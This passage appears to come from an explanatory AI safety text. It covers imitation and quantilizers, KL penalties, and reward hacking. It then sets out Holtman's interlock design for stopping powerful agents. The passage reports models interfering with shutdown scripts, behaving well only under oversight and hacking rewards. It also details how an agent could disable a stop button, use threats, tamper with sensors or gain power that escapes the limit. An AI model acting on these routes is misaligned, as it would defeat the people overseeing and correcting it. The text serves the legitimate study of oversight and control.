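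They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

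| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These results fit the predicted-author explanation well. The imitators, when given the role of an AI, chose what their training text had led them to expect of AIs. Adding good examples also helped more than removing bad ones. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is less consistent, because adding more of them made no difference on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and picking one of two written options is very different from seizing resources.

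Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did so on 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs now did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct with later training.

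The effect could be worse for more capable systems. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's concern that models may behave much worse once they classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text they learned from is far more negative about such AIs. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Developers might therefore try to give the model a better character to imitate. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the training documents. In each reflection, an assistant with a fixed set of values commented on what it had just read. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

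The main results come from models that had also received further training on conversations. These models made better choices in moral dilemmas when reflections appeared throughout the training text, but not when the same reflections were added only near the end of training. The gap was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in a larger one. Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well after further training, with misaligned choices at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. The two teams used different documents and tests, so it isn't clear how much the timing matters.

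In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented trading task, where a model could choose a ship by a charter's rules or by profit. The largest model trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

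Baines and colleagues then repeated the further training after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

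## Does the limit hold when an imitator is optimised further?

An imitator has little reason to seek power, but it can't do much better than the people it copies, so developers of language models rarely stop at imitation. They train a model to predict text, then usually train it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, a program might reward the model when a mathematical answer is correct or when its code passes tests. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person could have written the answer, so this stage doesn't limit the model to human ability.

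Reinforcement learning also brings back the incentive that imitation removed. Suppose the office wants the cup robot to do better than the cleaner it learned from, and starts giving it a point for each cup. The robot's reward now depends on what its actions do in the world, so dodging the caretaker can once again increase that reward. The robot starts from its imitation-trained policy, called the base policy, which almost never dodges the caretaker. Designers hope to improve the robot somewhat while keeping it close enough to the base policy that dodging stays rare.

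### Choosing at random among the best plans

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a base policy, here the imitator, might take by their expected reward and keeps the best fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would pick it. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer behaves exactly like the imitator. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it turns into a maximiser that can only choose actions the imitator might take.

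Suppose the cup robot's base policy chooses among a thousand equally likely plans for the evening, one of which includes dodging the caretaker. That plan collects the most cups, so a maximiser follows it every evening. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks one of the ten best plans at random, so it dodges the caretaker one evening in ten, a hundred times as often as the base policy.

The factor of a hundred is the most that this *q* allows. Let β(*a*) be the probability that the base policy gives to action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by *q* so that they add up to 1 (an action on the borderline may get less). For every action, therefore,

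$$Q(a)\le\frac{\beta(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times that from using the base policy. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each decision, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are among the top 1%. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous.

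MIRI adds that no other strategy does better under the same guarantee. If a strategy gave some action a probability above β(*a*)/*q*, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. The best strategy therefore gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does. The design discourages power-seeking only as far as the base policy does. A quantilizer will seldom seize resources, or build a second AI system to maximise the reward on its behalf, if the people it imitates hardly ever would, even when the expected reward is very high.

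A common shortcut, best-of-*N*, draws *N* actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, so it becomes at most *N* times as likely as under the base policy. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. But as *N* grows, the chosen action is increasingly likely to be one whose score overstates how good it is. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this in models that control robots, and tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates instead. The base policy completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 candidates, some settings raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but the setting that spread the choice most widely lost most of that gain.

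### Where the guarantee runs out

Over 10,000 independent decisions, a one-in-ten-thousand risk per decision gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the base policy. The risk relative to the base policy can increase further when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose *q* is 1/8 and a disaster requires one particular pair of choices. If the quantilizer treats each choice separately, it can make that pair 64 times as likely, but only 8 times as likely if it ranks pairs and chooses among the best eighth of them.

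In an extreme example, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy does each half the time. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting string as software. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 that treats each minute separately can choose its preferred trade every time. A million ordinary trades could then encode a hostile AI, which the base policy would have produced with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole sequences of actions, but the longer the sequence, the less the quantilizer can improve on the base policy at each step.

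The guarantee also allows a multiple of the risk the base policy already carries. If the base policy causes a disaster in 1% of decisions, the guarantee gives no protection for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Even ordinary human behaviour may be a poor base policy, because small acts can have very good or very bad distant consequences. These might cancel out on average when a person acts, but a quantilizer could multiply the harm without multiplying the benefit.

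*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this condition precisely. The guarantee on overall performance holds when actions can be much worse than their score suggests but not much better. If there is no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to narrower jobs where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

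Carey also tested the design on three simple control tasks with flawed rewards. A car that should have driven to a finishing line earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited all three rewards, so the car sat on the right-hand hill and the robot fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than reinforcement learning on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small *q* also discards most of the demonstrations, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

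How to train a large model to be a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a researcher's reply to a reader of the newsletter from the research organisation Forethought.

### A penalty for leaving the base policy

Language-model developers commonly use a different restraint, called KL regularisation. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained policy π departs from the base policy β. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the departure:

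$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the cup robot's base policy dodges the caretaker once in a thousand evenings and the trained robot does it every evening, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the base policy never dodges the caretaker, even a tiny chance that the trained robot will do so makes the divergence infinite. The measure's main attraction is that a finite limit on it rules out anything the base policy would never do.

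The penalty restrains rare actions much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. A policy limited only by that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38%, while the quantilizer can't raise it above one in ten thousand. This is because KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, whereas the quantilizer's limit applies to each action separately.

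In training on human preferences, a second model usually provides the reward by predicting which answers people would prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that if training optimises too hard against this model, the predicted reward may keep rising while people's real preference for the answers levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-*N* sampling.

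Other simple measures of distance are worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A limit of 0.01 would let the robot give a 1% probability to an action that the cleaner would never take, if that action had the highest expected reward.

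### What an uncertain imitator can't rule out

In practice the base policy only approximates the person. Suppose the cleaner never blocks a doorway, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives that action a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is still very close to the cleaner. A robot that also blocks the doorway 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the cleaner is infinite because it sometimes does what the cleaner never would. A limit of 6.9 nats from the imitator would allow the robot to block the doorway every time.

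Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap is hard to close. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, giving shorter programs more, as the universal prior does. After a month of recordings, one leading candidate is "acts like the cleaner" and another is "acts like the cleaner until the fire alarm goes off, and from then on does whatever earns the most points". If the alarm has never sounded, both have predicted every action equally well, and the second has less weight only because it is longer.

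Let Δ be the number of extra bits in the longer program. Then

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something, *U* is the rule for counting reward, and *E* is the new event, such as the alarm. *v* is the target level of reward, which can be just short of the maximum, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. The third term is the length needed to specify the product of *v* and ξ. The constant *d* covers the code that searches through possible policies.

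The second candidate's weight is at least about 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Once the alarm sounds, the trained agent can therefore switch to the reward-maximising policy with a total divergence of about Δ bits, however long it then runs. If Δ were 20, the total would be 13.9 nats. Most of the divergence occurs at the switch, and afterwards the agent behaves as one surviving hypothesis predicted.

More recordings hardly help, because the amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. As the imitator sees more of the world, the simplest event it hasn't seen becomes more complicated, so *K*(*E*) grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that *K*(*E*) grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

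The theorem proves that a dangerous policy exists within a modest limit on divergence, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on whether near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself, and no company trains on the idealised imitator. Still, the theorem removes the most natural reason for trusting the penalty, which is that an agent must be harmless if the demonstrator is harmless and the divergence is small. Quantilizers have a milder form of the same weakness, because their factor of 1/*q* applies to the imitator's probabilities rather than the demonstrator's.

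### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a teacher in a written conversation and another played the student. After each student reply, a program that rates the mood of text gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for a more positive mood. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The original Mixtral model served as the base policy, and the researchers strictly limited the teacher's total divergence from it over the whole conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

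With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Many empty replies fit into 256 tokens, and the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few silences used much of the limit, but later ones used very little, because a predictor that has seen several blank turns assigns a high probability to another. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time.

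A limit of 10 nats lets a trained model do in every conversation something the base model does in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained model was further from real teachers than its distance from the base model suggests. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 picked the base model's teaching over the 20-nat model's 88.7% of the time.

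In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment supports the part of the argument that says simple behaviour requires little divergence. It doesn't show a model adopting a policy because that policy maximises reward in general, and the only harm was a bad lesson.

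### A base policy that rules more out

Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true demonstrator μ stays among its plausible candidates, the probability ν(*a*) that it gives to an action is never higher than μ(*a*), and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

An agent that stays within some distance of this imitator therefore stays within the same distance of the person. In the earlier example of a robot with three candidate models of the cleaner, a weighted average gave blocking the doorway a probability of 8.4%, so always blocking it would put the robot 2.5 nats from that average. The cautious imitator gives blocking the doorway a probability of zero, so no finite limit permits always doing it.

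The cautious imitator may leave the agent no permitted action, so the agent must sometimes refuse to act and ask the demonstrator. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. Comparing several networks might be a step towards it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the restraint to reduce performance somewhat. The fix works best against things the demonstrator would never do, because a limit of 10 nats could still let the agent regularly make a mistake that a person makes once in 22,000 times.

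### Does reinforcement learning make language models seek power?

The most direct comparison so far found a rise, then a larger fall, in behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, for instance in mathematics and coding. At each stage the model responded to the same 76 written scenarios from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for such behaviour, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour.

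After training on example answers, the model did so in 25.0% of scenarios. The rate rose to 38.2% after training on preferred and rejected answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% before these last two stages to 22.4% after them. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct mathematical answers gives little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown.

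This is limited evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. The scenarios test what a model writes rather than what it does with real tools, and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The final rate could also be low because the model had become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning.

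Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added to each scenario a short instruction either to protect the system's ability to finish its task or to accept oversight. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-30B gave responses that the judge labelled instrumental.

| Version | Told to protect its ability to act | Told to accept oversight |
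|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Trained for longer reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Further training made the model easier to steer in both directions, so a single rate is weak evidence of whether it became safer. Whoever writes the prompt has more control over the trained versions than over the base model, which helps only if that person wants the right thing.

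*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) finds a change that such scenarios could miss. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the program that scores answers. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other's said it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

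| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues found that the effect of the model's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 percentage points early in reinforcement learning to 78 late in it. Reward need not become a trained system's goal, as Turner argued, but this result suggests that long training can push a model in that direction. Caring about the grader's verdict could give a capable model a reason to gain influence over the grader, though it isn't the same as seeking power. The figures don't measure the change from the imitation-trained start. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it could make them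 much more likely to behave well only under oversight, even when the reward didn't favour this.

The link between reinforcement learning and resistance to shutdown is still mostly a hypothesis. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown script to keep solving problems. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may reward models for working around obstacles, including instructions. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after that training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results from twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

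Newer tests use more realistic tasks but have the same gap. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into software engineering tasks and checks whether the agent complies. The agent's goal in these tests comes from its instructions, so compliance is weak evidence of how an agent that acquired a different goal during training would behave. The test would also count an agent as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to send the request.

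## How would an interlock stop an agent that becomes too powerful?

A limit on divergence keeps an agent close to its base policy, but even a small divergence can include a large gain in power. Designers could instead limit the agent's power directly with an interlock, like the one that switches off a microwave oven when somebody opens the door. Unlike the oven, an agent that earns reward for its work has a reason to break its interlock before it can be switched off. In 2021, Holtman published a design, the safety-interlock agent, meant to remove this reason.

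### Planning in a world without interlocks

Like Holtman's oracle, this agent acts in the real world but chooses its actions in a deliberately inaccurate planning world, a method he calls counterfactual planning. His usual example is an agent that runs a factory and earns a point for each paperclip. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It adds its latest observation to a record of earlier situations, actions and results.
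2. Its learning system uses the record to improve a prediction function, *L*, which estimates how likely each next state of the world is, given the present state and the agent's action.
3. It builds a planning world that starts from the present state and uses *L* to project what each policy would lead to.
4. It finds the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the planning world.
5. If no interlock has triggered, it takes that policy's first action in the real factory. Otherwise it does nothing.

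The interlocks have an effect only in step 5. In the planning world, people can press the stop button, and the agent may predict that they will, but the agent keeps making paperclips afterwards.

Suppose the factory makes 10 paperclips a day, the discount rate is 0.99 per day, and the agent predicts that people will press the button after ten days. It could disable the button at the cost of half a day's work, or 5 paperclips. Its projected totals depend on whether the button works in the world where it plans:

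| Plan | Button stops the agent in the planning world | Button has no effect in the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 96 | 1,000 |
| Disable the button | 995 | 995 |

An ordinary planner disables the button, but Holtman's agent leaves it alone because, in its planning world, disabling it would lose 5 paperclips and gain nothing. The button works in the real world, so the agent stops on the tenth day without having tried to prevent it.

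Holtman's agent can know all about the button and still have no direct reason to interfere with it, so the design doesn't depend on hiding the button. Holtman pointed out in an online discussion that a curious agent would eventually discover a hidden button, and safety would then depend on how the agent reacted.

Holtman argues that even a very intelligent agent would not remove the interlocks to increase its reward, because the agent that maximises paperclips exists only in the planning world. The real agent carries out the action that the planning produces. His argument is correct for an agent built to his specification. But if training had given a neural network a goal involving real paperclips, a case of inner misalignment, the network would have no reason to plan in a false world.

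### The stopping rule

The real agent is always in one of two modes, go or stop. At each step, the following rule sets the mode:

$$\text{mode}=\begin{cases}\text{stop} & \text{if the mode is already stop, or the button is pressed,}\\ & \text{or } t>T_{\max},\ \text{or } U_p>U_{\max}\\[4pt] \text{go} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The button lets people stop the agent when they see it do something unexpected or unwanted. It works no matter what presses it. A critic asked how an agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it, and Holtman answered that his design doesn't try to. He didn't trust any learned classifier to tell the difference in every emergency, and preferred to accept that a rock might occasionally halt the factory.

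The time limit, $T_{\max}$, stops the agent after the permitted number of steps even if nobody can press the button, for example because an accident has incapacitated the supervisors.

The last condition limits power. An agent whose abilities suddenly grew might act too fast for people to reach the button or correct it in any other way. The rule therefore compares $U_{\max}$, a limit set by the designers, with the total reward that the agent expects under its best plan:

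$$U_p=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step *t* of the planning world. The agent has to calculate this quantity anyway to choose its policy, so the interlock needs no separate measuring device.

Once the mode changes to stop, it never returns to go, and the agent takes a null action at every step. Holtman notes that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown procedure instead. This would be safer if, for example, the agent were pouring molten steel when the mode changed.

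### Why projected reward can measure power

Machine learning researchers usually treat $U_p$ as a measure of intelligence, since a more intelligent agent can obtain more reward in the same situation. Holtman treats it as a measure of power, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938), Russell defined power as the ability to achieve intended effects. He compared power to energy in physics because both can change from one form to another. For example, a persuasive person can acquire money or political office, and a rich person can hire clever advisers. Russell therefore warned against studying any one form of power in isolation.

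An interlock that counted only computers or money would have the fault that Russell described, because an agent could gain power in a form that the interlock didn't count. $U_p$ rises whenever the agent expects to make more paperclips, whether because it has become cleverer, bought a mine or won over the mayor.

In the factory, ordinary production of 10 paperclips a day gives a $U_p$ of 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000. Suppose the agent now finds a plan to take over its competitors, which would keep production at 10 a day for the first 30 days and raise it to 100 a day after that:

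$$U_p=\sum_{t=0}^{29}10\times 0.99^{t}+\sum_{t=30}^{\infty}100\times 0.99^{t}\approx 260+7{,}397\approx 7{,}660$$

If the designers set $U_{\max}$ at 2,000, the agent stops before it takes the first step of the plan. A meter on the production line would show nothing unusual for another 30 days, and by then the agent might be too strong to stop.

The discount rate determines how early this warning comes. With a rate of 0.99, a tenfold rise in production takes $U_p$ above 2,000 only if the rise is at most 218 days away. The agent could therefore begin a plan that would raise production tenfold in a year, and the interlock would stop it about five months later, unless the agent's preparations had already damaged the interlock.

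In Holtman's design, the agent also has no direct reason to keep $U_p$ low, because its planning world does not penalize a high projection. If the planning world included the limit, the agent might avoid any plan that would exceed it until it had found a way to disable the interlock.

In practice, no agent can search through every possible policy, so Holtman allows for an agent that finds only a reasonably good one. $U_p$ then depends on the best plan the agent has found. An agent that gains access to a bank's computers may score no higher until it works out how to turn that access into paperclips.

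### Threats and the race to the button

The design removes the agent's direct incentive to protect itself against the button, but Holtman describes an indirect one. The agent might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people there believe it works, as real people would, so they are likely to press it instead of giving in. The agent may therefore predict that its threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button. It would then also block access in the real world, where the button does work.

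If people always won the race to the button in the planning world, the agent would gain nothing by racing them. If the agent is almost certain to win, it expects to get so many paperclips through threats that $U_p$ exceeds the limit and the agent stops. Holtman recognises a dangerous range between these cases.

In the factory example, this range could be wide. Suppose successful threats would be worth the same 7,660 points as the takeover, while failed threats would be worth nothing because people would wreck the factory at once. If the threats succeed with probability *p*, their expected value is 7,660*p*. The agent would prefer them to ordinary production when *p* exceeds 13%, but the interlock would stop it only when *p* exceeds 26%, so it would make the threats when *p* is between those figures. Lowering the limit to 1,100 would narrow the range to between 13% and 14%, but any improvement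 of more than 10% in ordinary production would then shut the factory.

Holtman advises supervisors to watch for attempts to block the button. If supervisors can read and edit the planning world, they could also give the people in it powerful weapons or allies that real people don't have. The agent would then expect to lose a fight, so it would be less willing to start one.

But people in a planning world can also behave in ways that real people wouldn't. In Holtman's earlier simulations of a related agent, its owners could change its reward function through an input terminal. The terminal had no effect in the planning world, and the people there ended up physically attacking the agent. The same could happen with a stop button. People in the planning world might press it, see the factory keep running, and resort to force. An agent that predicts this has a reason to prepare defences against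 an attack that real people wouldn't need to make, because their button works.

### How the interlock could break by accident

The agent might damage an interlock for reasons unrelated to the interlock's purpose. For example, an agent that makes paperclips could use the metal and spare parts in a stop button. Holtman suggests putting such equipment far from the factory and providing a steady supply of scrap closer by, so that taking the equipment apart is never the easiest way to get materials.

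The learned model *L* could also wrongly predict that a cable is safe to cut, and the best action in the planning world might then disconnect the real button. Or random exploration might make a robot arm hit the interlock. Neither failure requires an incentive to resist being stopped, and both can happen in almost any system that learns while it acts.

An agent that has no reason to break its button may also have no reason to maintain it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse an older family of designs, called indifference methods, which compensate an agent for the reward it loses when people shut it down. They note that such an agent won't necessarily preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown, or make sure people have the information they need to give the right instruction. The interlock agent seems to have the same weakness. If a mouse chews through the button's cable,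 the agent would lose some production by mending it and gain nothing in the planning world.

Carey and Everitt therefore require more than obedience. They prove that shutdown control benefits the user, or at least does no harm on average, if an agent meets three conditions. It must shut down when told to, ensure that people ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and always be in a position where stopping does no harm. Holtman's design aims at the first condition, obedience. A factory agent that had made itself the town's only source of electricity could still shut down whenever someone pressed its button, but people might be afraid to press it.

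Holtman accepts that no technique can reduce these risks to zero for an agent in a complex environment. He recommends giving any potentially powerful agent several independent safety mechanisms, so that they are unlikely to all fail at once.

### A learned model that contains the off switch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Holtman how the design would work in an agent that learns its whole model of the world from experience. Byrnes imagined the model as a huge web of ideas, one of which means "I get turned off". If designers could find that idea, they could block any reasoning that passed through it, but he didn't see how to find it reliably. The system might reinvent the idea after they deleted it, or might have four unconnected ways of representing being turned off.

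Holtman replied that the designers don't have to find it. They write the outer structure of the planning world by hand, so that at each step the policy chooses an action, *L* predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. The system learns only *L*. Even if *L* accurately predicts when somebody will press the button, the press can't stop the planned agent from acting, because the outer structure doesn't allow it. With a perfect *L*, the direct incentive to protect against the button is provably zero.

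The incentive returns if *L* makes certain large mistakes. In one of Holtman's examples, *L* wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the factory, so the agent tries to prevent the press. In another, *L* partly ignores the planned action and predicts what the real computer would do, which includes stopping after a press. If *L* weights the two predictions equally, the agent expects half its production to continue after a press. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone is then worth about 548 paperclips, while disabling it is still worth close to 995.

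Holtman considered such a mistake very unlikely in a high-quality learning system. But he acknowledged in the 2021 paper that the agent's record may not rule it out. Every past action came from the agent's own computer, so a model that simulates the computer and ignores the planned action can fit the record perfectly. He relied on a preference for simpler models and on random exploration to favour the right model, though exploration is also one way the agent might damage its interlock.

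The stopping rule makes this harder to learn. After a press, the real agent takes only the null action, so its record contains no examples of what ordinary actions would do then. Any earlier runs in the record that ended with a press show production stopping every time. It stopped because the machines received no commands, but a learner might conclude that the button itself disables them. An oracle whose screen is never blank has a similar gap in its data. Holtman's answer to Byrnes seems right about where designers should leave the interlock out, but it depends on the model generalising correctly to a case it has never observed.

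### Bounded reward and the honeypot button

The agent relies on a sensor to count paperclips. The sensor sends the number to the agent's computer, which stores it in a memory register. The agent could raise that number by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor or changing the register. Changing the register is particularly dangerous, because an agent that interferes with its own computer could destroy the interlock software inside it.

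Tampering could be extremely attractive. If the agent can write 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ into the register, even a 1% chance of success is worth more than any honest production. The power limit helps here, because a plausible plan of this kind pushes $U_p$ far above the limit and the agent stops. But Holtman also wants to make tampering less attractive in the first place, so he puts a ceiling on the reward:

$$R=\min(M,\ \text{sensor reading}),\qquad B=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}M=\frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

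*M* is a generous estimate of how many paperclips the agent could make in one step without tampering, and *B* is the most that any plan can earn. If *M* is 15 a day and the discount rate is 0.99, *B* is 1,500. Ordinary production earns 1,000, so perfect tampering would add at most 500, and a 1% chance of it is worth at most 5 paperclips.

Holtman would also surround the sensor and the computer with safety zones, using detectors like those in burglar alarms. The agent loses β × *B* points for each time step in which the detectors report a breach. Suppose it finds a way to enter that the detectors would miss 99% of the time. If β is 200, the 1% chance of detection carries an expected penalty of 2*B*, which is more than the agent could ever gain. But very large penalties may lead the agent to divert resources to guarding the zones against anything that might set off an alarm, and its defences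 could endanger passers-by.

As an alternative, Holtman proposes a honeypot, a deliberate temptation that shows when the agent has learned to defeat the detectors. The designers put a button in its own zone and promise a reward *H*, larger than *B*, for pressing it. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than *H* but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way past the detectors will therefore go to the honeypot first, and pressing the button triggers an interlock. This interlock is also missing from the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it before pressing the button.

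In the factory, *H* might be 1,600 and the penalty 2,000. If the detectors always caught the agent, it would lose 400 points by pressing the button. If they caught it three times in four, it would gain 100 on average, so it would press the button while its methods were still poor. Supervisors could also monitor the agent's plans. Holtman suggests adding up the predicted chances of a breach or a honeypot press from 50 to 500 steps ahead, and raising an alarm if the total gets too high.

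### Power that the limit misses

The ceiling on reward can disable the limit on power, although Holtman proposes both. This is an inference from his formulas, not a failure he describes. If reward can't exceed 15 points a day, $U_p$ can't exceed 1,500, however much control the agent gains. A limit of 2,000 would never stop it, even if it controlled every factory and government in the world. For the interlock to work, the designers have to satisfy

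$$U_{\max}<\frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

They could lower the limit to 1,200, but the factory would then stop as soon as the agent expected to make 13 paperclips a day by honest means.

Even a well-chosen limit can miss power that makes reward more secure without making it much larger. Suppose the factory already reaches its ceiling of 15 on 99 days in 100 and loses the hundredth to power cuts, so $U_p$ is 1,485. By taking over the regional electricity grid, the agent could prevent the cuts and raise $U_p$ to 1,500. This would enormously increase its control over people but raise the measure by only 1%, less than a routine repair might. The agent has an incentive to take over the grid if doing so loses it fewer than 15 paperclips.

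However, $U_p$ measures the ability to achieve only one goal. Turner and colleagues' measure of power averages over many reward functions, so control of the grid would count even if it hardly helped with paperclips. That average would be much harder to calculate for a real agent, whereas the agent already calculates $U_p$ when it plans.

A honeypot would make the limit more sensitive to one kind of power. An agent that could reliably get past the detectors would expect to collect the 1,600 points as well as its 1,000 from paperclips. This would raise $U_p$ to about 2,600, and the interlock would stop the agent before it pressed the button. But the honeypot would reveal only an ability to defeat detectors, not other kinds of power such as influence over a government.

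The limit can also stop an agent that has gained no power of its own. If wire becomes so cheap that the factory can triple its output, $U_p$ rises to 3,000 and the agent stops. The interlock also stops only the agent it is built into, not any sub-agents that agent has already started.

### Who would set the limit?

Holtman doesn't specify who should choose $U_{\max}$ or how. For the similar problem of choosing a reward ceiling that stays suitable for the agent's whole lifetime, he suggests letting people update the ceiling through an input terminal. People could update the power limit in the same way. Because the limit has no effect in the planning world, the agent would have no direct reason to manipulate the people who set it.

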